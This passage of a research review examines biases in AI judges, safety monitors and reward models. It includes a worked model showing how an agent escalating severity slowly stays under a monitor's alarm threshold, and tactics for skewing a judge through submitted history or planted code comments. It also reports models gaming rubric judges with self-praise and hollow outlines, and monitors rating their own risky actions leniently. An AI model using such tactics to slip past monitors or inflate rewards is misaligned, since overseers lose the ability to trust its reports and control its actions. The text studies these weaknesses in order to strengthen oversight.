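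*AMEL* has a single author, and 7.1% of the replies could not be read as a "yes" or a "no". The measured effect of 0.17 standard deviations would shrink to 0.025, close to zero, if all of those replies had gone against it, and grow to 0.32 if they had all gone the other way. The worst case is very unlikely, because DeepSeek V4 Flash still showed a shift of 0.20 with only four unreadable replies out of 8,190.

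### Which way the verdicts moved

The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Temkit concludes that histories push models towards "no", but the definition of the bias score implies the opposite. For histories with mostly "no" answers and for balanced ones, the score is

bias score = P("no" after the history) − P("no" in a fresh conversation)

A negative score means the model answered "no" less often. For histories with mostly "yes" answers, the formula uses "yes" instead. The table shows all three on the same scale.

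| History | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

On this reading, every kind of history made the models more lenient, by 8.9 points on average. The headline figure of 5.4 is smaller because the third score has the opposite sign and partly cancels the other two.

Other results in *AMEL* support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five borderline comments in all ten fresh conversations, but accepted each one all ten times after a history of mostly "no" answers. On the code items, both kinds of history raised the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama-3.2-3B would begin their replies with "yes".

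The models also said "yes" 6 points more often after mostly "no" answers than after mostly "yes" answers, which suggests contrast. An earlier summary on the project's code page, chutapp's *AMEL*, described the effect as assimilation and put the ratio between negative and positive histories at 2.6. The later paper describes assimilation when the history matches the item's correct answer and contrast when it doesn't. A general rise in "yes" answers would produce the same pattern, because Temkit coded "yes" as the correct answer for two thirds of the items, including the ambiguous ones.

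A verdict that differs from the one a judge gives in a fresh conversation isn't always less accurate. In fresh conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of only 0.13 on the code items, although Temkit had written a third of them to be clearly good. The correct verdicts in the history may have made this overly strict judge more accurate.

### Five turns and fifty

Five turns of history shifted the verdicts as much as fifty did, and the correlation between the length of the history and the bias score was practically zero. The one exception was Llama-3.2-3B in the test of first-word probabilities, where the effect kept growing between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after mostly "no" answers and by 13 after mostly "yes" answers. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so a single turn may be enough to produce the full effect.

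Temkit's test of whether the position of one-sided turns matters is inconclusive. Temkit put five turns with mostly "no" answers at the start, at the end or at intervals in an otherwise balanced conversation of 50 turns. Averaged over GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama-3.2-3B, the bias scores on the code items were similar, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. But a fully balanced history of 50 turns had already produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 for these two models, an average of about −0.38, so the 45 balanced turns can account for the whole shift.

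Most of this shift depends on the history containing judgments. When Temkit replaced the 50 balanced turns with simple factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, the score fell to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 for Llama-3.2-3B.

### When the judge writes its own history

In ordinary use, the earlier verdicts come from the judge itself. Temkit ran a smaller test of this kind, in which three small models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Any competent judge would show a similar rise with this order, so it is not evidence that earlier verdicts influenced later ones.

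When good and bad items alternated, the share of "no" answers showed no trend. Yet the average bias score, relative to fresh conversations, was −0.116 in this interleaved order and −0.015 in the fixed one. Temkit recommends mixing the items, which avoids long runs of one verdict, but in this test it did not bring the verdicts closer to those from fresh conversations.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) offers a way to separate the influences on a judge that works through a batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected items one after another, and each rating depended on the one just before it. The first item in a batch also behaved differently from the rest, and some batches were stricter overall. In simplified form, the paper's statistical model is

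tendency to accept = merit of the item + β × previous verdict + γ (first item only) + strictness of the batch

If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a positive β means assimilation and a negative β means contrast. The batch term matters when an evaluator compares two systems, because a system whose outputs land in a strict batch will look worse than it is. Because verdicts also depend on the last rating, it is risky to assume that the position of earlier verdicts never matters.

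Earlier ratings can also change how a judge uses its scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money, from −50 to +50. They modeled the strength of the rating as proportional to the size of the amount raised to the power ρ. For GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when the model rated each amount in isolation, 0.34 to 0.56 when it could see its earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when it rated all the amounts together. Doubling the amount strengthens the rating by 13% when ρ = 0.18, by 37% when ρ = 0.45, and by 93% when ρ = 0.95.

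These ratings were of imagined feelings, not the quality of work, but they suggest that a model can use earlier ratings as reference points to distinguish between cases it would otherwise score almost alike. The benefit was uneven, because separate runs of the same model differed widely once the model could see earlier ratings.

### A thousand borderline items

Suppose a judge would accept each of 1,000 borderline items with a probability of 50% in a fresh conversation. Someone who controls the five items before each one in the same conversation can raise this probability by 13.5 points, the average shift that Temkit measured on the most uncertain items. The expected number of acceptances then rises from 500 to 635.

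Many more verdicts would differ from a first round of fresh judgments, but mostly by chance. If the judge made the fresh judgments a second time, about 500 verdicts would change, 250 in each direction. With the history, about 500 would still change, but 318 would go from "no" to "yes" and 182 from "yes" to "no". An evaluator who looked only at the number of changed verdicts would miss this shift toward "yes".

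If the evaluator judges everything in long conversations anyway, the chosen history should be compared with the history the item would otherwise have had, not with a fresh conversation. *AMEL* reports a regression with separate estimates for the items labelled as ambiguous. The table converts these estimates into acceptances, using the definition of the bias score.

| History before each item | Extra acceptances per 1,000 ambiguous items, compared with fresh conversations |
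|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | 207 |
| Balanced | 161 |
| Mostly "yes" | 39 |

Someone who replaces a balanced history with mostly rejected items gains only 46 acceptances, but placing mostly accepted items before a rival's entries reduces the rival's acceptances by 122. These figures are averages over 12 models, several of them small, and a large current model's verdicts would probably shift less.

A candidate can influence the conversation history without access to the judge's prompt if it can submit several items and the evaluator processes them in order of arrival. The results on search passages and in *AMEL* both suggest that submitting a few poor items just before the real one would help the real one. The poor items would be rejected correctly, so no single verdict in the records would look wrong. The method could backfire on a judge that assimilates, as Llama-2-70B did in longer batches,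 and it fails if the evaluator opens a new conversation for each item.

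## Monitors that read a long history: authorship, pushback and gradual change

An evaluator grading essays can stop earlier essays from influencing a verdict by starting a new conversation for each one. A monitor that watches an agent can't drop the history so easily, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which is fine during a backup but not when an agent is secretly moving data out of a company. In its experiments, monitors generally caught fewer malicious tasks when they saw the agent's individual actions without its reasoning, probably because a single action reveals little.

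The agent also writes much of this history. It chooses the order of its actions, how quickly they become more serious, and how it describes them. If it can reply to the monitor, it can dispute a verdict. In some systems the monitor is the same model in the same conversation, so it judges what looks like its own earlier work.

### An action in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues tested this last arrangement in March 2026 with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. They compared three formats:

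- In the baseline format, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one set of experiments, models wrote code changes (patches) to fix reported bugs, then rated whether the patches were correct. The researchers chose bugs that an older model, Llama-70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. The programs' own tests showed which patches worked.

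A useful monitor rates working patches higher than failing ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation. When the patch appeared as the monitor's own work, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. These figures cover only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not all ten models.

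A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.92 can let many more failing patches past a threshold that a developer has already set. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor rejects 95% of failing patches and 5% of working ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. If the ratings of failing patches then rise until the AUROC is 0.92, and nothing else changes, the same threshold catches only 63% of them. At 0.89 it catches 54%. Real ratings won't follow these curves exactly, but in the experiment the ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can't gain much.

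In a separate set of experiments on security, the researchers added comments to the code, written as if by its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this prompt injection, and asked the monitor whether to approve each one. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. Someone who can plant a comment in the code may therefore benefit both when the agent writes the vulnerability and when it reviews the patch, without access to the monitor's instructions.

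In a simulation in which an assistant handles company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more or less had no consistent effect on the bias.

Developers have a practical reason to use the riskier formats. A follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to add and takes little extra compute, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the text. Khullar and colleagues also note that the resulting leniency resembles collusion, in which a model deliberately covers for a copy of itself. But the leniency appears in models that are very unlikely to be scheming, so a lenient verdict on a model's own action is weak evidence of a hidden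 plan.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other models or from people. This is called off-policy evaluation. In on-policy evaluation, a model judges what it has just produced. When the patches came from another source, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn format, so a developer who relied on that test would expect neither format to reduce the monitor's accuracy. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches and one another's, the inflated ratings were concentrated among the ratings models gave their own patches.

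Tests with fixed answers can even suggest the opposite bias. In one comparison, ten models rated how harmful fixed answers to ethical questions were, and seven judged an answer more harshly when the conversation presented it as theirs. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. But fixed examples sometimes do reveal leniency. In 200 computer-use situations, half involving phishing or scam emails, the models still underestimated the risk of some actions that appeared in their own turn, although none of them had produced the actions.

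Telling the monitor who wrote an insecure patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers told the monitor that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the patch's origin. Each model's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The researchers didn't vary the stated author in the other formats, so it remains unclear whether a note that someone else wrote the action would reduce the bias there.

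The results suggest that the models somehow recognize their own work. Similar evidence exists for self-preference, a separate bias in which a judge favours its own outputs over other models' outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges guessed whether they had written each output. Self-preference differed sharply between outputs they recognized and outputs they didn't, especially in programming tasks. Familiar wording didn't fully explain the preference, because judges still favoured their own programs when the comparison included only the outputs whose wording they found most predictable.

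Self-preference is harder to interpret, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models on medical conversations. As Claude Opus's conversations improved, the share of competing conversations it ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, even though it scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same action and changing only how the conversation presents it.

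The self-attribution experiments did not test agents over many turns, so they don't show whether the bias grows during a long session. The medical experiments found no consistent link between self-preference and the number of turns, but that result may not carry over to self-attribution.

### Pushback after a verdict

A monitor that objects to an action may receive an argument in reply. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much more persuasive an argument is when it comes as a reply. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, writing out their reasoning. When another model had reached a different answer, the researchers showed its full reasoning to the first model in one of two ways. In the follow-up version, a user presented it as a challenge to the model's previous answer. In the side-by-side version, a single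 prompt contained both answers, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model adopted the other answer.

| Model | As a follow-up | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
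| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is the only exception, and the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini could be due to chance. The follow-up format also made models more likely to abandon wrong answers, but the effect was larger for correct ones. On average, the eight models abandoned a correct answer 45% of the time after a follow-up and 31% of the time in a side-by-side comparison. For incorrect answers, the figures were 66% and 56%.

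The tone of the challenge also mattered. A short, confident remark that the answer should be a different one succeeded 84.5% of the time, while a neutral message that gave the other answer and told the model to consider its previous analysis succeeded 24.1% of the time. Neither gave reasons, but the instruction to consider the previous analysis may explain part of the gap. The quality of the argument still had some influence. When another model scored a sample of the arguments on a 25-point scale, successful challenges scored an average of 0.89 points higher than the original arguments, and failed challenges scored 2.58 points lower.

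These were multiple-choice questions, and a monitor with strict instructions might be less likely to change its verdict. The two versions also differed in wording, and a side-by-side comparison can have its own position bias. Even so, the large differences for the Llama models are a reason not to let an agent argue with its monitor in the conversation where the monitor gave its verdict.

This seems to conflict with self-attribution bias, since a model that is too lenient towards its own work should defend it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies in the same models. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them resist changing it. But they also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared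 with advice that agreed. A model that monitors its own actions could therefore overlook a risk at first, then withdraw a correct objection when the user insists that the action was safe.

A statement from the accused doesn't always help their case, though. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors in criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. About 70% to 80% of the verdicts stayed the same, and more models became harsher after the statement than became more lenient. One GPT-4o-mini juror would have acquitted the defendant without the statement. After reading it, the juror acknowledged the defendant's regret but found their privileged position and manner unsympathetic. An agent that explains itself to a monitor may therefore harm its own case.

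### A reference point that moves

An agent can also influence a monitor without arguing, by making its actions more serious in small steps. A simple detector model shows when this would work. Suppose the monitor gives each action a severity x and compares it with a reference point r, its idea of what is normal. It raises an alarm if the gap, x − r, is greater than a margin τ. After each action, the reference moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

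new r = r + α × (x − r)

If α is 0, the reference never moves. If α is 1, the monitor compares each action only with the one before it.

Now suppose the severity rises by s at every step, starting from a reference of 0. Between two actions, the reference closes a fraction α of the gap and the agent adds s to it:

next gap = (1 − α) × gap + s

The gap stops growing when the two changes cancel out (α × gap = s), so it settles at s/α. The table shows the first seven steps for α = 0.5, τ = 2 and s = 0.8.

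| Step | Severity | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.23 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 4.01 | 1.59 |

The gap settles at 1.6 and never exceeds 2, so this monitor never raises an alarm, no matter how serious the actions become. A monitor with a fixed limit of 5 raises an alarm at step 7. The monitor with the moving reference would have caught the same action if the agent had jumped straight from 0 to 5.6.

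An agent escapes detection if its severity rises by no more than α × τ per step, which is 1 point in this example. At that rate, it reaches a severity of 10 in ten steps. The limit is lower if the reference updates more slowly. With α = 0.25, the limit is half a point per step, and a rise of 0.8 per step triggers an alarm at step 4.

The model supports judging actions against a fixed standard, such as a written list of what the agent may never do without permission, and also reviewing the whole history. Suppose the reference is the average severity of all earlier actions. If severity rises steadily from zero, this average is always half the severity of the current action, so the gap between them keeps growing and exceeds 2 at step 6. An agent could still stay within the margin by escalating more slowly as it goes, so using the average only delays it. An agent can't get around a fixed limit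 this way, but a fixed limit misses harm spread over many small actions, such as sending out a confidential file one paragraph at a time. To catch that, a monitor has to look at the actions together.

### Human judges and gradual misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known human experiments on this question. In the first, 76 people looked at a picture of a jar of pennies in each round and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents per round until they reached $14. In rounds 11 to 16, when both groups saw the same estimates, the group with the gradual rise approved 52%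 of them and the group with the sudden jump approved 24%.

The detector model matches some of this. With α = 0.5 and a margin of $1 (10% of the true amount), the gradual rise produces a gap of at most 80 cents and no alarm, while the sudden jump produces a gap of $4. In the model, people also get used to the higher figure, and approvals after the jump did rise, from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16. But with these settings the gap after the jump shrinks to $1 by the third round, so both groups should then have approved the estimates equally often, but approval was still 24 percentage points higher in the gradual group in the last round. The model also doesn't account for the increase in the gradual group's approvals from 26% to 61% between rounds 11 and 12, when the estimate barely changed.

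A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether participants' beliefs had shifted. After 12 rounds, they estimated the amounts themselves and earned money for accuracy. The average estimate was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump, so even the gradual group's estimates had moved less than a third of the way to $14. Many people must have approved figures they thought were too high. They had a small financial incentive to do so, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried a 10% chance of a $5 penalty, an average cost of 50 cents. Both groups had this incentive, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. An AI monitor would normally have no such incentive.

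These results are no longer reliable evidence, even about people. Bazerman has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. In February 2025, he wrote that a direct replication of one representative study had failed. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind papers they wrote with Gino. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a separate study in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. That study was about people's own conduct, so it doesn't show that observers overlook gradual misconduct by someone else.

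The design is still useful for testing AI monitors. An evaluator could show a monitor the same serious action after a gradual build-up, after a long run of harmless actions, and in a new conversation, then compare the alarm rates. If the monitor's reference point shifts during the history, it should raise fewer alarms after the gradual build-up than after the harmless actions.

### How far the evidence from AI judges supports the model

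None of the experiments on AI judges and monitors described here used a gradually worsening series of actions, so the support for the detector model is indirect. The closest match is the threshold priming that Chen and colleagues found in ratings of search results. In a version with four opening passages and eight later ones, both GPT models rated the later passages significantly higher after irrelevant openings than after excellent ones, one on eight of the ten topics and the other on nine. We'd expect this if the opening passages set the reference. But an average over eight passages doesn't show how quickly the reference moved afterwards, and Llama-2-70B showed no significant difference on seven topics.

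Temkit's finding that five turns of history shift verdicts as much as fifty is evidence against a slow-moving reference but is compatible with a fast-moving one. With α = 0.1, the reference would cover only 41% of the distance to a new level after five turns but more than 99% after fifty, so longer histories should have had a clearly larger effect. With α = 0.5, it would cover 97% of the distance in five turns, and the two histories would have almost the same effect. The finding therefore doesn't rule out gradual influence, since a fast-moving reference is the kind that a gradually escalating agent can exploit most easily.

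In Temkit, verdicts also shifted almost as much after balanced answers as after mostly "no" answers. This is harder to reconcile with the model, because a reference that follows the content of the history should have moved much less after balanced answers. Temkit's histories kept a constant mix of good and bad items, so they can't show how a judge responds when items steadily get worse.

Some judges may hardly adjust to the history. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples after receiving new context. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with rare words, which the researchers treat as a sign that the judge had less prior knowledge of the subject. Such a judge would be hard to influence through gradual change on familiar kinds of harm, but might be easier to influence on unfamiliar ones. This rigidity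 is a fault when the context does change whether an action is safe.

Whole-history review also depends on the monitor's ability to use a long history. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the relevant detail halfway through. When the monitors had a second session for comparison and a rule to apply, their average accuracy declined smoothly as the sessions grew longer. But two of the seven went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions had predicted the drop. A developer therefore has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will review.

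## Reward models and training against a biased judge

When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, training makes the kinds of answers the judge wrongly favors more common. The damage depends on whether the model in training can influence the cause of the judge's error. Position bias and self-certification (statements inside an answer that assert its own quality or completeness) therefore have very different consequences in training, because the model writes its own text but rarely controls which slot the text appears in.

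### How a score becomes a training signal

Wang, Hao and colleagues split a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. They define reward hacking as training in which the average bias rises while average true quality stays level or falls.

Bias itself has two parts. One depends on the response y, for example on its style or on what it claims about itself. The other depends on circumstances that the evaluator sets, such as the slot:

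score = quality(y) + text bias(y) + slot bias + noise

Many training methods, including GRPO, build on a rule called the policy gradient:

update = average of [score × ∇ log π(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change to the model's parameters that would make y more likely. A higher score means a stronger push towards y. If every response had the same score, the pushes would cancel, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 and can't all rise. Any part of the score that is unrelated to what the model wrote also cancels on average. This includes noise, and it includes slot bias if the evaluator assigns slots without regard to the text. Only quality and text bias remain, and training increases both.

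### Fixed and random slots

When responses are assigned to positions at random, some win only because of their position, and training reinforces them. Over many comparisons, about as many similar responses lose for the same reason, so position bias acts as noise. Training can often work despite a lot of noise, as the experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show.

A fixed order is harmless if it adds the same number of points to every response in a group, because GRPO cancels a shared bonus. But the bonus doesn't cancel when the judge only names a winner, as many judges do. Suppose a judge compares each of four responses with the same opponent, which always comes second, and adds a bonus b to whichever response comes first. Each of the four scores 1 if its quality advantage over the opponent plus b is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

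| Quality compared with the opponent | Reward with b = 0 | Reward with b = 0.2 | Reward with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With b = 0.2, training reinforces a response that is worse than the opponent. With b = 0.4, every response wins, so every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from this prompt. Putting the opponent first causes the opposite error, making good responses lose.

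How much this matters depends on the judge. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on pairs with a known better answer. They presented the answers in one fixed order, in the reverse order, and in an order chosen at random for each pair. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, where the judge must identify the answer that follows explicit instructions. The last column shows the accuracy gap between each judge's best and worst arrangements, averaged over six benchmarks.

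| Judge | One fixed order | Reverse order | Random order | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.27 |

RRM-7B's 46-point gap is possible only if the fixed order usually puts the better answer in the same slot. Otherwise, gains on some pairs would offset losses on others. Its two results average 52.7%, which is close to chance. Shuffling the answers removes the slot's advantage, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to tell which answer is better.

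Under the logistic model used earlier for candidate order, if all the pairs were alike, RRM-7B's results would correspond to a slot bonus of b = 1.00 and a quality difference of d = 0.14, so the slot would count about seven times as much as quality. Random order makes this bias fair to every response, but a bonus of that size still weakens the reward. The chance of winning, averaged over both orders, is ½ × [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]. For two nearly equal answers, it rises about a fifth more slowly with quality than it would without the bias.

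### Position bias in reward models

Developers can also introduce position bias when they train the reward model itself. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a generative reward model for creative writing that writes a critique of two texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. They took its first training examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. To counter this, they showed Claude each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs that it judged correctly both times. Even with these balanced examples, the new model started with a bias in the opposite direction, towards the second text.

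Jia and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, again with each pair in both orders, and rewarded it for agreeing with known preferences. The share of verdicts for the first text gradually moved to about 50% but kept swinging from batch to batch, so they gave correct verdicts less weight when they went to the slot that the batch favoured. If 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch go to the first text, a correct verdict for the first text counts 0.8 and one for the second counts 1.2. This visibly reduced the swings. An even split is still weak evidence that a judge ignores order, because the judge could favour the first slot for some kinds of text and the second for others.

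Standard reward models score one response at a time, but the order of a list in the question can still affect their scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option to different places in a question's list and checked whether the reward model still gave its highest score to the response that named it. All five models showed position bias. On school mathematics questions with the options in running text, an older model based on DeBERTa was 37 points more accurate when the correct option came last than when it came first. The four newer models favoured the first option. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a leaderboard of reward models, had a gap of 24 points on the mathematics questions and none on BigBench, a broader collection of tasks.

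The model in training can't rearrange the user's list, but it has some control over the cue because it chooses which option to name. It could learn to name the first option when it is unsure. This is still a prediction, because Fein and colleagues measured the reward models but did not train another model against them.

### Models that learn to praise their own work

Self-certification is part of the text, so training can exploit it. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a second judge added 0.5 to the reward of any response that praised itself. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics. Ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus lowered it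 to 23.7.

In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but didn't begin to exploit a bonus for self-praise until about step 478. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, so the reward for good work discouraged it. The model could praise itself, and did so in 95% of attempts when a prompt told it to. In nearly every run with exploitation, the frequency of the exploited behavior then rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. A developer who checks for self-praise only in the first few hundred steps could miss it.

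The researchers added the bonus themselves, so these runs show that a model can find and exploit such a preference, but not that ordinary judges have one. Jia and colleagues report a case without an artificial bonus. Their writing model often appended an explanation of how well its text met the request. These explanations made up 22% of the average response after training with a conventional reward model that outputs a single number, and 4% after training with the pairwise generative reward model.

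The conventional reward model had been more accurate beforehand, identifying the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the generative one. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples was therefore a poor predictor of which reward model would resist exploitation. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

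### Claims of completeness without the content

In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues reported a larger effect with an ordinary judge. They prepared a small language model for reinforcement learning in two ways. In the imitation version, it learned from complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. In the distillation version, the small model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, again seeing the rubric, supplied only probabilities for each next token. They then trained both versions on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

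At step 600, a keyword filter flagged 75.2% of the imitation version's responses for claims that they were correct or met the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the distillation version's. On a question that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the imitation version's response listed the parts of a derivation as if it had already supplied them, and included claims that it met the criteria and was at least 7,000 words long. The judge gave it full marks. The distillation version's response gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

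The filter had flagged 3,082 of the imitation version's 4,096 responses. The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The unflagged responses kept their original scores. The average over all 4,096 fell from 0.83 to 0.42, so the flagged responses lost an average of about 0.54 points.

These cases were chosen because they contained suspicious phrases, so the loss of 0.54 doesn't describe typical responses from a model trained with a rubric. The selection also makes the distillation version look safer than the evidence supports. Its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but only 1.7% of its responses were eligible for regrading, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.017.

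Held-out questions give a fairer comparison, with GPT-4o-mini grading every response under similar strict rules. For the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models, the imitation version scored 0.682 and the distillation version 0.735. For the larger model, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. The distillation version still did better, but the gap was far smaller than on the regraded training responses. The two comparisons used different judges and questions, and GPT-4o-mini may have missed some unsupported claims.

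Self-certification can also stop a model from learning. At step 600, the original judge gave full marks to all eight of the imitation version's responses on 41.2% of the questions. As in the example with a fixed opponent, the rubric score then gives GRPO no signal for favoring one response over another.

### Anchor or false evidence?

A statement that an answer meets the criteria fits the definition of an anchor because, like a planted prior score, it is an opinion that the judge reads before giving its verdict. But it may instead work because the judge accepts the claim as evidence. For example, if the rubric asks for a derivation, the judge may mark that criterion as met because the response mentions one.

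Another run by Wang, Shi and colleagues favours the second explanation. They instructed the larger model to write a complete answer and did not mention maximizing its score. Reinforcement learning then led the small model to write outlines. One response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation contained instructions to provide a numerical example and discuss performance, but did neither. It received 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a filter for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading them lowered the overall average from 0.677 to 0.362. The outlines name the topics in the rubric but give no opinion of the answer's quality, so they contain little that could act as an anchor.

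Judges also make this kind of mistake when the answer contains no self-praise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

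Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge. A language model produced the descriptions behind this classification, so the exact shares are uncertain. But each type is a form of lenient checking that a response could easily exploit by claiming to be complete.

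A third possible explanation is that self-certification earns some of its reward because it sounds certain. Fein and colleagues found that putting an expression of uncertainty before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also usually preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

The regrading results don't show whether the judge treats a claim as an anchor or as evidence, because the new instructions both barred credit for claims and required quotations. A better test would add a claim about one criterion to an otherwise unchanged answer. If the claim works as an anchor, it should also raise the scores for criteria it doesn't mention. If the judge accepts it as evidence, only the score for the named criterion should rise. The judge would need to score each criterion in a separate call, since scores within one reply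 influence one another.

### Training with both orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues use both orders when Rubric-ARM supplies rewards. The judge compares a new response with one from the same model, then compares them again with the slots reversed. The reward is the average of the two results:

reward = ½ × (win in the first slot + win in the second slot)

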